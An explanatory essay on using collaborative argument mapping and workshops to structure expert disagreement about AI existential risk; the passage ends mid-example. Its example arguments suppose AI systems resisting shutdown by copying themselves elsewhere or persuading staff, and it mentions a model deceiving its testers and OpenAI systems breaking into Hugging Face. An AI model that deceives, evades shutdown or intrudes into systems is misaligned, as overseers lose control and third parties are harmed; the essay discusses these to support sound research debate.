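# Collaborative argument mapping among AI safety experts

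## What an argument map is and why AI risk experts might need one

In collaborative argument mapping, a group draws the structure of a debate together. The resulting argument map puts each claim in its own box and uses lines or arrows to show which claims support or oppose others. Teachers of critical thinking use these maps most, but lawyers, intelligence analysts and policy staff use them too. Using them for AI risk is newer and largely untried. Experts who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is would build one map of their arguments and then go through it box by box.

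### The parts of a map

Here is a short argument of the kind such a group might start from:

> Developers will one day build AI systems that outperform people at research, strategy and persuasion. Nobody can fully specify what people want such a system to do, so some of these systems will have goals their developers did not intend. A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot reach the goal after someone switches it off. So people could lose control of some of these systems. Some engineers answer that software is a tool and has no goals. Others say an operator can always switch the system off, though a system that plans better than its operators might copy itself elsewhere first.

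This condenses the worry about misaligned goals, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies as the more prominent of two routes to extinction in the literature (the other runs through accidents and misuse, such as engineered pathogens). As a map, in indented form, it looks like this:

- C. People could lose control of some advanced AI systems.
  - Reason, made up of P1, P2 and P3 together:
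    - P1. Developers will build AI systems that outperform people at research, strategy and persuasion.
    - P2. Some of these systems will have goals their developers did not intend.
      - Reason: nobody can spell out in full what people want such a system to do.
      - Objection O1: AI systems are tools and have no goals of their own.
    - P3. A system with almost any goal will act to keep itself running.
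  - Objection O2, to the step from P1–P3 to C: operators can always switch a system off.
    - Reply: a system that plans better than its operators might copy itself elsewhere first.

C is the conclusion. A premise is a claim offered as a reason for another claim, and P1, P2 and P3 are co-premises, which support C only when taken together. In *Argument Mapping*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (2009) describes co-premises as several claims that make up a single reason. A simple way to recognise them is to remove one and see whether the others still support the conclusion. Without P2, the argument describes very able systems that keep doing what their developers wanted, which doesn't threaten anyone's control. A claim such as "companies will hand decisions over to AI systems to keep up with competitors" would be a separate reason for C, with its own arrow, and would still support C if P2 were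 false.

The inference is the step from the premises to the conclusion. People who argue in prose tend to leave it unstated, so they often miss that someone can accept every premise and still reject the conclusion. O2 is an objection to the inference. An engineer who relies on the off switch may grant that AI systems will be capable, have odd goals and try to keep running, and deny only that loss of control follows. O1, by contrast, is an objection to a premise. Some software shows this difference. In Argumentation.io, the subject of Daily Nous' *An Accessible and User Friendly Argument Mapping App* (2023), the inference has its own box, and users can attach an objection to it just as they would to a premise.

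### Argument maps and their neighbours

Other kinds of diagram also use boxes and arrows, and a group that mixes them up will draw an unreadable diagram. *Concept mapping, mind mapping and argument mapping* (Davies, 2010) compares three kinds. A mind map links any idea to any other by association. A concept map links concepts with phrases such as "leads to" or "is part of". An argument map links whole statements by inference. Davies uses the global financial crisis as an example. A concept map can show the crisis's causes and effects, but it is hard to see how one could show the argument that the United States should have intervened earlier.

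A group working on AI risk is most likely to confuse an argument map with a causal map, which shows what causes what. Arrows in the two maps can point in opposite directions. For example, if a model being tested lies about what it has done, a causal map would have an arrow from an unintended goal to the lie, because the goal would produce the lie. An argument map would have an arrow from the lie to the claim that the model has an unintended goal, because the lie is evidence for that claim.

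A Bayesian network is a stricter object. Its nodes are variables (does the system have an unintended goal, yes or no?), its arrows show which variables depend directly on which, and every node carries a table of probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that feed into it. The joint probability of everything in the network is then the product of these conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

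If the small example were drawn this way, with P1 to P3 as the parents of C, the group would need to specify eight probabilities for C alone, one for each combination of true and false among P1 to P3. The group could then compute how the probability of C changes when the probability of P2 changes. An argument map alone does not allow this calculation, but it lets people record an objection before anyone has worked out how much it matters.

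A fourth notation starts from questions. Around 1970 the design theorist Horst Rittel and his colleague Werner Kunz devised issue-based information systems, or IBIS, to help groups work through political planning decisions. The abstract of their paper, which the CogNexus Institute reproduces, mentions hand-operated versions already on trial in government. In IBIS an issue is a question, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument supports or opposes a position or, as *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988) adds, another argument. New issues that come up on the way get the same treatment. Part of the AI example would become:

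- Issue: how can a developer keep the power to shut down a very capable AI system?
  - Position: put the switch in hardware the system cannot reach.
    - For: the switch works whatever goals the system has.
    - Against: the system might persuade someone who has access to it.
  - Position: train the system to accept shutdown.
    - Against: the training might fail without anyone noticing.
      - New issue: what evidence would show that the training had worked?

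IBIS suits the early part of a conversation, when people are still working out what the question is and nobody has a conclusion to defend. However, it captures the structure of an argument only loosely. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991) criticises IBIS for leaving out how issues depend on one another. In the example, the question of a protected switch matters only if the system would resist shutdown, but IBIS has no way to record that. It also has no way to show co-premises separately, so a three-part reason like the one for C appears as a single "for".

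Argument mapping is older than this software. Van Gelder traces it to a nineteenth-century logic textbook by Richard Whately. In 1913 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published charts for laying out the evidence in a trial, with a symbol for each piece of testimony and lines to the facts it tended to prove. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin added the warrant, a general statement that justifies the step from the evidence to the claim. When the warrant is written down, a critic can ask what backs it, and so question the inference as well as the premises. Neither scheme was easy to redraw by hand, and interest grew quickly only in the 1990s, when computers simplified editing the diagrams.

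### Why AI risk is a candidate

Arguments about AI risk tend to be long. A much-discussed example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case for existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity's future. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets Carlsmith's premises beside its own claims, and together they form an argument with about seven steps: (1) the relevant systems arrive in the not-too-distant future (Carlsmith's date is 2070); (2) they have advanced capabilities; (3) some know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training; (4) some develop goals that match the intended ones during training but diverge from them afterwards; (5) some of those systems seek power; (6) this permanently disempowers humanity; and (7) the disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe.

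With a chain like that, small differences add up. The probability that all seven links hold is the product of the probabilities of each link given the ones before it. An expert who gives every link 95% ends at about 70%. One who gives every link 80% ends at about 21%. These two would look like members of opposing camps if they compared only their final numbers, although they disagree only mildly at each step. Two other experts could both end at 21% while disagreeing completely about which link is weak. (The product covers one route to catastrophe only, so it is a floor on the total risk.)

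Terminology also causes confusion. Severin Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that answers in earlier surveys shifted with the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so his survey defined it as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Even so, one respondent objected that today's language models have no motivations or objectives, while another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. Both could be right, because they are talking about different systems.

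No one can settle the matter by waiting for the result either, since a test of the last link would be the catastrophe itself. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, an interview with Mounk, the philosopher Dan Williams attributes the "spectacular" disagreement about even fairly basic things partly to this sort of uncertainty. Earlier links are easier to study, and evidence on them does arrive.

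Field's survey is the closest thing to a picture of how experts divide over individual claims. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. To choose the claims, he had a language model extract objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, and reworked the most common into nine statements, which respondents scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of them bear directly on the small map above:

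| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

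Field reads the answers as two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that the risks are overstated and that being able to switch it off is enough. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to seek self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. On average, though, the groups barely differ on self-preservation, which is close to P3 on the map, and differ widely on the off switch, which is O2. If that held up, much of the dispute would be about the inference, which a list of premises would not show.

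That condition is doubtful. The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one seventh, as they would be if only seven people had answered. Most of these researchers also came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the work.

The survey's other main finding is that many respondents didn't know AI safety terms, and those who did worried more. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea behind P3, that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the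 arguments more than from rejecting their premises.

The evidence for this is weak, though it may be true. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, either one of three warnings or a news article that did not discuss existential risk, and then asked for their scores again. The scores hardly changed. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a poor test of what a long, structured discussion could do, but the result is a reason to doubt that experts will change their minds once they have seen the argument laid out.

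The public debate has split into factions. In September 2026, the New York Times article *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorted executives into those who want to slow down (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), those who want to speed up (Jensen Huang of Nvidia), a middle group, and two who had changed position, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. After OpenAI's own systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Altman said it might be time to slow down. This looks like evidence about an early link in the argument changing his view. *Doomers and boosters*, published in The Standard that month, described much the same factions.

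These lists sort people by what they want done, but people can want the same thing for unrelated reasons. The New York Times places both Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang of Meta in the middle. Zuckerberg thinks the real danger is AI concentrated in a few companies. Wang co-wrote a strategy paper that describes superintelligence as the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb, and he has argued for deterrence between states. An argument map would put them in quite different places.

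### Agreement, understanding and gaps

People who propose mapping a debate often have several aims, and a workshop can achieve one while failing at another.

The most obvious purpose of an argument map is to help experts agree. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn a polarised argument into joint work on strategy. They propose two prerequisites that all sides might accept: that people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and that rival powers stay stable enough to make this possible. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and two researchers who expect gradual change wrote down together what they agree on. Neither effort needed a map. A group can also reach superficial agreement by choosing vague words or deferring to whoever talks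 most.

Participants understand a disagreement when each can correctly state what the others believe and why, even if no one has changed their mind. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect gradual change, think this is hard for anyone already committed to a rival worldview (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). It can still happen without agreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports that an earlier collaboration between opposed experts took months and brought little convergence, but indicated that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and causal models and much less in their moral values.

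Participants can also use a map to find gaps, meaning things the debate needs and nobody has supplied. The small map has at least three. O1 has no reply. "Lose control" has no definition, and could mean losing one server for an afternoon or permanently ending human authority. The argument also relies on an implicit premise, one its author never stated, that somebody will give these systems enough access to computers, money or people to act on their goals. Finding a gap may well push people further apart, and a facilitator who measured success by agreement would count that as a failure. For example, a participant who notices that O1 has no reply has a new reason to doubt C.

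### How thin the record is

There appear to be no published controlled tests of argument mapping workshops with AI safety experts, and hardly any accounts of such workshops taking place. *Synthesizing Expert Knowledge on AI Safety Risks*, an undated memo to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends collaborative argument mapping as a way to find "areas of agreement, disagreement, and gaps". It also lists joint construction of Bayesian networks, scenario planning, participatory system mapping and prediction markets as alternatives. The memo is one person's suggestion, posted on a code-sharing site. It describes no workshop and gives no results, so it is not evidence that the method works. Its most useful advice is that NIST should form hypotheses about each method's strengths and weaknesses and test them experimentally before settling on any method.

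## Running a mapping workshop with experts

Nobody has published a standard procedure for mapping a dispute among AI safety experts. Hahn, Madsen and Reed (2022), in *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond*, propose one for scientific disputes in general, with policymakers as the intended readers. It has eight steps:

1. Find the relevant literature.
2. Mark the individual arguments in it.
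3. Transfer them to a machine-readable template.
4. Build the argument map.
5. Ask the proponents of the rival theories to comment, clarify or add material.
6. Invite the wider research community to vote and comment.
7. Combine the votes.
8. Publish the map together with the votes.

Their pilot covered only the first four steps, on four papers, and the team did all the work without a panel of experts. The pilot is therefore evidence that people can build such a map with existing software, but it did not test whether experts would accept the map or benefit from it.

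In this scheme the experts never meet. A workshop adds a live stage, and the best-described technique for running one is dialogue mapping, which comes from business meetings. An organiser who combines the two would first choose a question, select experts, draft a map from the literature and settle terms. They would then map the discussion live, collect private judgements, return the map to the experts for correction and publish it.

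### From a topic to a claim

The organiser needs to narrow the topic to one claim that a person could accept or deny. Hahn and colleagues chose a dispute in psychology that had run for almost thirty years, over whether people naturally think about uncertainty in frequencies ("40 out of 100") or handle probabilities ("40%") just as well. "What should governments do about AI?" is a poor choice, because it has dozens of possible answers and no single conclusion for the premises to support. An IBIS diagram would suit it better.

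Vague verbs also cause trouble. "People could lose control of some advanced AI systems" is almost impossible to deny, since a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million can still agree with it. A more useful version would be "By the end of 2040, some AI system will keep running for at least 30 days against its developer's attempts to shut it down." Experts can give that a probability and argue about it. But it is also narrower, so someone whose main worry is that companies will gradually hand their decisions to AI systems will feel that the group is discussing the wrong thing. The organiser should find out about such objections before sending the invitations.

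### Whom to invite

The organiser needs a group with several capable defenders of each main position. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for a project on AI risk because they disagreed about it.

The most common mistake is to invite whoever is nearby. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI* summarises interviews with 17 people, and a reader objected that the vast majority seemed to work for companies building AGI, for the funder Open Philanthropy, or for its close allies and grantees. A map made by such a group could represent the group's views accurately and still omit the objections that outsiders find most convincing. If the organisers also hand out reading by leading members of the same circle before polling the participants, the results mostly reflect who was invited.

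People "opposed" to the claim may think it is false, or they may think it distracts from harms that AI already causes. Many researchers made the second complaint when an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe that exchange as part of a wider tension between two overlapping communities, "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety". A critic who makes this complaint might accept every premise about shutdown and still object to spending a day on it. That objection is about priorities, so mapping it needs a different claim and probably a different workshop.

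Hahn and colleagues would not rely on leading experts at all. They argue that people who have argued over a question for years struggle to describe it fairly, that the two sides often disagree about which evidence is relevant, and that the wider field eventually settles scientific disputes. These are good reasons to have outsiders vote on the map, but weaker reasons to exclude the leading experts while the group builds it, because those experts know which premises their arguments depend on.

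A workshop can take a lot of recruiting. *Issues Mapping* describes a project on genetic engineering in New Zealand, for which Cronin and Jackson signed up 46 scientists who worked on the technology and 47 members of interested groups, such as environmental and Māori organisations, in 2003 and 2004. They invited people as individuals, in confidence, and asked for personal opinions rather than official policy. They then interviewed 66 by telephone and 24 at length in person, and ten came to a half-day workshop. People willing to spend an afternoon with their opponents may well be more moderate than the rest, and the same would probably be true for AI risk.

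### The seed map

A seed map is a draft made from the literature before the experts meet, so that they don't spend the morning on arguments everyone has already read. It draws on a few texts from each side, chosen because they disagree in different ways. Hahn and colleagues used the paper that started the dispute, an experiment that questioned its assumptions, a conceptual criticism and a review of the whole literature.

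The analysts found each paper's main conclusion easily, but the structure of the argument was much harder to identify because even a moderately complex text can support several reasonable reconstructions. For the first paper, each analyst therefore read and marked the text alone before they met to compare. They divided the other three papers between them, so only the first got this check. They also adopted rules to limit their own influence. They copied each paper's wording and shortened it only with visible ellipses. They preferred general links such as "supports" to finer categories that require more interpretation. They left out a study's methods until somebody disputed them, because a result rests on a design, data and statistics, each with its own supports, and there is no natural place to stop.

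That last rule works well for AI risk. Suppose the evidence for P2, that some systems will have goals their developers did not intend, includes an experiment in which a model deceived its testers. The seed map needs only one box for the finding. If an expert says that the test instructions provoked the deception, the mapper adds the instructions to the map, along with the objection to them. Verbatim text works less well, because arguments about AI risk often run for pages and a group reading from a screen needs short boxes. As a compromise, the mapper can put one plain sentence in the box and attach the original passage.

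A seed map can also do harm, because experts may correct what is on it without asking what is missing. The organisers' choices would be easier to notice if they had two people from opposed camps each draft a seed map, then brought both to the workshop.

Cronin and Jackson built their diagrams from interviews instead of texts. They gave each of the 24 interviewees eight cards naming issues in the debate and asked them to place each card on concentric circles according to how central the issue was to them. Interviewees put the environment in the innermost circle 18 times, and it was equally central for scientists and community members, which surprised both groups. Ethical and spiritual questions divided the two groups most. Workshop participants discussed these diagrams but did not revise them. According to *Issues Mapping*, participants did not find the diagrams alien because they had supplied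 the answers. An argument map, however, needs revision during the workshop because it contains claims about which reasons support which, and an expert may think a link is wrong.

### Settling terms

Some participants won't know every term in the seed map, and some will use the same term differently. A short questionnaire can reveal which terms are unfamiliar. Field asked respondents to rate how well they knew eight terms, on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Four terms came from AI safety and four from machine learning, and each set ranged from widely known to specialised. An organiser could use a similar questionnaire, which would take each expert five minutes. Testing both fields matters because a safety researcher who has never heard of "empirical risk minimisation" (training a model to make as few errors as possible on its examples) needs as much help as an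 engineer who has never heard of "instrumental convergence".

Two people can both know a term well and mean different things by it. David Manheim and two colleagues designed a card-sorting exercise to address this problem, as part of their work on MTAIR, a large computer model of the AI risk debate. An expert gets a set of movable cards, each with a term from AI or AI safety, and groups them in whatever way seems useful for understanding them. While sorting, the expert talks through choices and doubts and adds cards for anything missing. The expert can duplicate a card to put it in two groups. The interviewer asks why certain cards belong together, how the groups relate and whether other people would agree.

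The workshop is meant to show how each expert divides up the subject before anyone asks for probabilities. Manheim and colleagues give the example of "mesa-optimisers", roughly, trained systems that have learned to pursue objectives of their own. Researchers dispute the definition, so experts asked how likely mesa-optimisers are will be estimating different things. When the team described the exercise, they had tested it only internally and had found no way to summarise the results except by long discussion. They planned to use it with outside experts, but no results from such sessions appear to have been published.

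Studies in other fields offer some practical guidance. Manheim's version is an open sort, in which participants invent the groups, rather than a closed sort, in which the researcher supplies them (*Visual Similarity Perception of Directed Acyclic Graphs*, 2017). That study used paper cards because earlier work had found them more consistent than sorting on a computer. In *AI for All* (2024), seven people each sorted ten AI incidents into given categories in about an hour, and the researchers thought more than ten would be difficult. Single terms take less reading than incidents, but an open sort involves more talking, so ten to fifteen terms seems a sensible limit.

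This step should end with a short glossary, in which a disputed word with two meanings gets two entries. The group can easily spend the whole morning on definitions, or choose one that decides the argument in advance. For instance, if "agent" means "a system with its own goals", then calling an AI system an agent already assumes that O1, the objection that AI systems are only tools, is false.

### Mapping live

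Jeff Conklin's dialogue mapping uses IBIS notation. *A Tool for Wicked Problems*, a guide from Conklin's own CogNexus Institute, describes a session in an ordinary meeting room with a projector. The mapper sits at the computer, listens, and types a paraphrase of each contribution as a question, a possible answer, or an argument for or against an answer. Everyone sees the new box immediately, and the mapper checks it with the speaker before moving on. People may talk in any order. If somebody criticises an answer from half an hour earlier, the mapper attaches the criticism to that answer.

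Suppose an engineer says, "Come on, we'd cut the power, and who would give it the keys to the data centre anyway?" The first half answers the question of how people could stop the system. The second half is phrased as a question but works as an argument, so the mapper types "Nobody will give such a system control of its own hardware" and asks whether that is right. The engineer says no, some company surely will, but the point was that no company has to. The mapper then changes the box from a prediction to a claim about what is possible, "Developers can avoid giving such a system control of its own hardware." Without the check, the group might have spent twenty minutes arguing against a claim nobody had made.

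The mapper also has to ask whether each objection is to a premise or to the inference. The engineer's revised point is that loss of control is avoidable. Someone who expects loss of control to happen could accept that, so the point is an objection to neither. The mapper might then ask whether the engineer thinks developers will actually be careful, and the answer would probably supply a premise that the other side disputes.

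The CogNexus Institute claims that people repeat themselves less when they can see that the mapper has recorded their point, and that someone usually points at the screen when the discussion starts to repeat itself. These claims are plausible, but they come from the method's promoters. The institute also reports seven years of continuous use in one setting, which suggests that people found the method worth the effort. Kim (2002), in *Rearchitecting a Software Platform*, tried dialogue mapping as a beginner on a consulting project for a small gaming company and found it extremely valuable, though Kim both drew the maps and judged them.

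The most common drawback is that mapping slows the meeting. A report in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's on one of Conklin's workshops found the case for the technique compelling, but noted that the mapper's active part in the meeting slows it down and can look disruptive. Experts who are used to quick argument may dislike waiting for the mapper to type.

The New Zealand workshop used the same kind of check without a mapper. Participants worked in matched pairs and asked each other questions, avoiding assertions and rebuttals. They wrote down what their partner said and read it back. Seven of the ten returned a questionnaire two weeks later, and most comments were positive. One person no longer assumed that all scientists favoured genetic engineering but had not changed their own view of it. A few thought the process was limited because they had not changed anyone else's mind. With one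 workshop and no comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this came from the diagrams rather than the pairs, the facilitator or the shared meal.

### Private judgements, corrections and publication

Once the group has a map, each expert judges the boxes privately, so that nobody hears other people's answers before giving their own. Everyone should respond to every box, with "no view" as an option, because silence is easy to misread. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a longer write-up of the 17 interviews, warns that when it reports how many people held a view, the others did not necessarily disagree, since not every topic came up in every interview. The main practical failure is a map so large that people get tired and rate the last third carelessly.

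Hahn and colleagues want to ask experts how confident they are in each rival theory and how strong they find individual arguments, with space for comments. Their model is the Initiative on Global Markets at the University of Chicago, which polls a panel of economists on prepared statements and publishes both the totals and the individual answers.

Next, the mapper returns the map to the people whose arguments are on it, and each either accepts it as a fair statement of their view or asks for a change. This needs to happen quickly. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, the gap between interview and write-up was mostly one to four months, and in one case a year, and the author admits that opinions may have changed in between. Some experts will not reply, and others will use the chance to reopen the debate, so it helps to set a deadline and ask people only about their own boxes. If two experts still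 disagree over how a link should run, the mapper can record both versions.

The workshop publishes the map with the judgements attached. The map should be in a format that other programs can read, because mapping software does not last. Compendium, a free program popular with dialogue mappers, had its last release in 2014. Hahn and colleagues chose their own program, the Online Visualisation of Argument tool (OVA), partly because it stores maps in an open standard.

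Published results can also go unused. The New Zealand government commissioned its dialogue projects partly to inform national policy. An independent review recommended that the ministry use dialogue in future science policy, but by then the ministry had redefined the aim as improving scientists' communication with local communities, and it did not act on the recommendation. An organiser should know before the workshop who will use the map and for which decision.

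### A workshop on AI controversies

Shaping AI, a research project at the University of Warwick, invited around 35 British experts to a workshop in London on 10 March 2023 to examine disputes about AI with visual tools. The experts came from science, government, industry, activism and the arts. The project's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) describes the workshop.

The organisers had selected five controversies, partly by consulting experts in 2021. One was about COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Another was about the transfer of British patients' data to Google DeepMind. The others concerned a study that claimed to detect sexual orientation from photographs, the "stochastic parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, and whether machine learning can lead to general intelligence. The day began with a presentation of the project's provisional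 findings. Each small group then received a dossier on a controversy, with a timeline, a list of the people and organisations involved, key documents and an analysis of the debate on Twitter.

Each group judged what "shape" its controversy was in, using a grid with axes such as the relevance of the issues, how widely people took part and who was responsible for the problem. The group then drew the outline that its judgements made on the grid. Afterwards, the groups used plasticine to model the controversy they thought society needed. The workshop produced an agreed shape for each controversy, with the group's reasons, and a list of recommendations. One was that governments should consult the public after the purely specialist phase of a controversy and before positions harden.

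This resembles an argument mapping workshop in its careful preparation and mixed groups, but the diagrams were quite different. Participants used each one to rate a whole controversy, so it had no premises and no place to attach an objection. The group that discussed DeepMind, for example, concluded that the particular breach of data-sharing rules was fairly easy to solve but that the wider taking of public data by private companies was hard to solve. On an argument map these would be two claims, each with its own reasons, and a participant could have accepted one and rejected the other. The published account reports the groups' agreed judgements but not how many participants dissented. The organisers had also presented their own findings first, which stressed the power of large technology companies, so it is hard to tell how independently the groups came to stress it too.

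### Live or in rounds, joint or merged, named or anonymous

A live meeting suits a group whose members may be misunderstanding one another, since the mapper can ask what somebody meant, but a mapper can't handle hundreds of people in a room. A Delphi study can include that many. Experts answer the same questions in several rounds, usually seeing a summary of the group's answers in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. However, a rating collected this way can hide a misunderstanding about the question, and a further round may not reveal it. A sensible combination is to build the map in a meeting with a dozen people and then send it to a few hundred.

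A group can draw one map together, or each expert can draw one alone and someone can merge them. Separate maps keep quiet people from being talked over and show who thought of what. OVA joins maps at the boxes they have in common, which worked for Hahn and colleagues because they were adding papers to a map they already shared. Experts working alone would phrase the same premise differently, so someone would have to decide whether "systems will resist shutdown" and "systems will act to keep themselves running" are the same claim. They may not be, since a system could copy itself elsewhere without resisting anyone. Merging therefore hides judgements that a live group would make openly. For a first workshop, a joint map is probably better if everyone first writes down their main reasons alone.

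Deciding whether to show participants' names is harder. In New Zealand people used first names only and did not have to say which camp they came from. AI safety is a small field in which many participants would recognise one another, so doing the same would hide little. Organisers can still keep the ratings anonymous, which matters to someone whose employer has a public position on the question. The argument for showing names is that readers can judge expertise and interests, and that people take more care over answers they have to defend. Organisers could name the people who made each argument on the map, if those people agree, and show ratings only by group.

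### Bias, formality and time

The mapper has a good deal of power. Buckingham Shum, in *Balancing Formality with Informality*, argues that any classification scheme commits its users to certain distinctions, and that this has a political side. Hahn and colleagues agree that no way of representing an argument is neutral. Checking each box with its speaker works well for fixing bad paraphrases, but it does much less about the arrangement of the map, because no individual speaker is responsible for which claim goes at the top or which objections sit next to each other. Returning the whole map to the speakers helps somewhat. Having a second mapper from the other camp would help more, but it would also lead to more arguments about the map itself.

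Formal notation can also get in the way of thinking. In *Formality Considered Harmful*, Shipman and Marshall conclude from their experience with interactive computer systems that many difficulties arise because people are unwilling or unable to make structure explicit. An expert with a half-formed worry about AI may not know yet whether it is an objection to a premise or to an inference, and may drop it if pressed to decide. Dialogue mapping partly solves this problem, since participants just talk and only the mapper has to use the notation. The mapper can also keep a corner of the screen for remarks that don't yet have a place on the map and sort them during the break. However, the more structure the mapper supplies, the more the mapper's own view of the debate affects the result. Participants therefore need to learn enough notation to notice a wrong link, which they can probably do in fifteen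 minutes with a small example.

Senior people may dominate any meeting, and a map could make this worse by making their points look agreed. Facilitators commonly have everyone write before anyone speaks, then hear from each person once before starting open discussion. BARD and SWARM, two group-reasoning systems developed for intelligence analysis, go further and hide contributors' identities. Private ratings let people judge the boxes on the map without pressure from others, but an objection that a junior researcher never dared to raise won't be there to rate. It is therefore worth collecting the notes people wrote at the start of the day and comparing them with the finished map.

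The complaint about time is the hardest to answer. Hahn and colleagues point out that recognised experts are scarce, that fewer still are willing to advise policymakers, and that those who do usually work unpaid on top of their jobs. Judging a finished map takes much less effort than writing a report, so staff and doctoral students could do the preparation and leave the experts only the parts that need them. This works for the seed map but less well for the live session, where the useful moments tend to come when two people who actually hold opposing views find out what the other meant.

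### A one-day timetable

The one-day workshop described below is an invented example. It has twelve experts, six who think the claim about shutdown is likely and six who think it is unlikely. The organisers provide a facilitator and a separate mapper. In the two weeks before the workshop, each expert spends half an hour on a call sorting ten terms and another half hour reading a seed map of about 18 boxes.

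| Time | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | The facilitator presents the claim and explains how to read the map. Each expert privately writes down a probability and the main reasons for it. | Twelve starting positions |
| 10:00 | The group settles the three or four terms that the card sorts showed to be most disputed. | A glossary, with two entries where necessary |
| 10:40 | Break | |
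| 11:00 | The group maps the premises live, starting with one contribution from each person. | Corrected premises, with objections |
| 12:30 | Everyone has lunch together while a colleague tidies the map. | A readable map |
| 13:30 | Six opposed pairs meet. Each person restates the partner's main point until the partner accepts it, and each pair writes one new objection or reply. | Up to six new boxes |
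| 14:15 | The group maps objections to the step from the premises to the claim. | Objections to the inference, with replies |
| 15:30 | Break. The mapper numbers the boxes and makes no more changes. | A fixed version of about 30 boxes |
| 15:50 | Each expert rates every box privately, with "no view" as an option. | Up to 360 ratings |
| 16:20 | The group goes through the objections that have no reply and decides who will work on each. | A list of open questions, with names |
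| 17:00 | Close | |

The two live sessions last 165 minutes in total. If each contribution takes three minutes to say, type and check, there is time for 55, or between four and five per person. That is enough to map one claim, but not the whole debate about AI risk. If the morning overruns, the facilitator can shorten the discussion of terms and let the mapper record two meanings. Cutting the private ratings would be worse, because the organisers could no longer tell which boxes the experts actually dispute.

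A week later each expert gets the map and spends about half an hour correcting it. The whole exercise takes nine hours per person, or 108 hours for the group. The same total would allow 108 people to spend an hour each reading and rating a map that somebody else had built, which is closer to what Hahn and colleagues have in mind. That would be the better use of time if the experts already understand one another and the organiser only wants to know how opinion divides.

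## Finding missing premises, undefined terms and unanswered objections

People reading an argument in prose tend to supply its missing steps without noticing. Someone who reads "AI companies are racing each other, so safety will suffer" fills in the premise that racing companies cut corners. On a map, one claim sits in a box under another, and the group can ask what connects them. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, who advocate mapping, argue that anyone can see the faults of a badly built map, while dense prose can seem rigorous. Even on maps, people overlook what they take for granted, so teachers use two checks.

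### Two checks for implicit premises

Van Gelder's company Austhink taught the checks with Rationale, its mapping software. Reasoning Lab's *Simple Argument Structure* explains them:

- **Rabbit Rule.** Every significant term in the conclusion must also appear in a premise. (A conjuror can't pull a rabbit out of a hat unless somebody put it there.)
- **Holding Hands Rule.** Every significant term in a premise must also appear in the conclusion or in another premise of the same reason.

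The University of Melbourne's *Workshop 2 Slides* (2023) use the argument that schools should ban uniforms because uniforms are expensive. The argument fails the Rabbit Rule because "should ban" appears only in the conclusion, and it fails Holding Hands because "expensive" appears only in the premise. Adding the implicit premise that we should ban expensive things fixes both problems. Once written down, that premise looks weak, because hospitals are expensive too. In the workshop, teams add such premises to a shared map and then ask what supports them.

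The checks show which words the missing premise needs, but a mapper still has to write it. "Schools should ban expensive things that children can do without" would also pass, and is much easier to defend. Austhink's *Using the Rabbit Rule* (2006) warns that a badly chosen premise creates as many problems as it solves. A fair mapper picks the most defensible premise that passes the checks. An argument that passes both checks is fully stated, but its premises may still be false.

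### An argument that AI threatens humanity

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct what they take to be the standard argument for existential risk from AI:

- P1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
- P2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- C. Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

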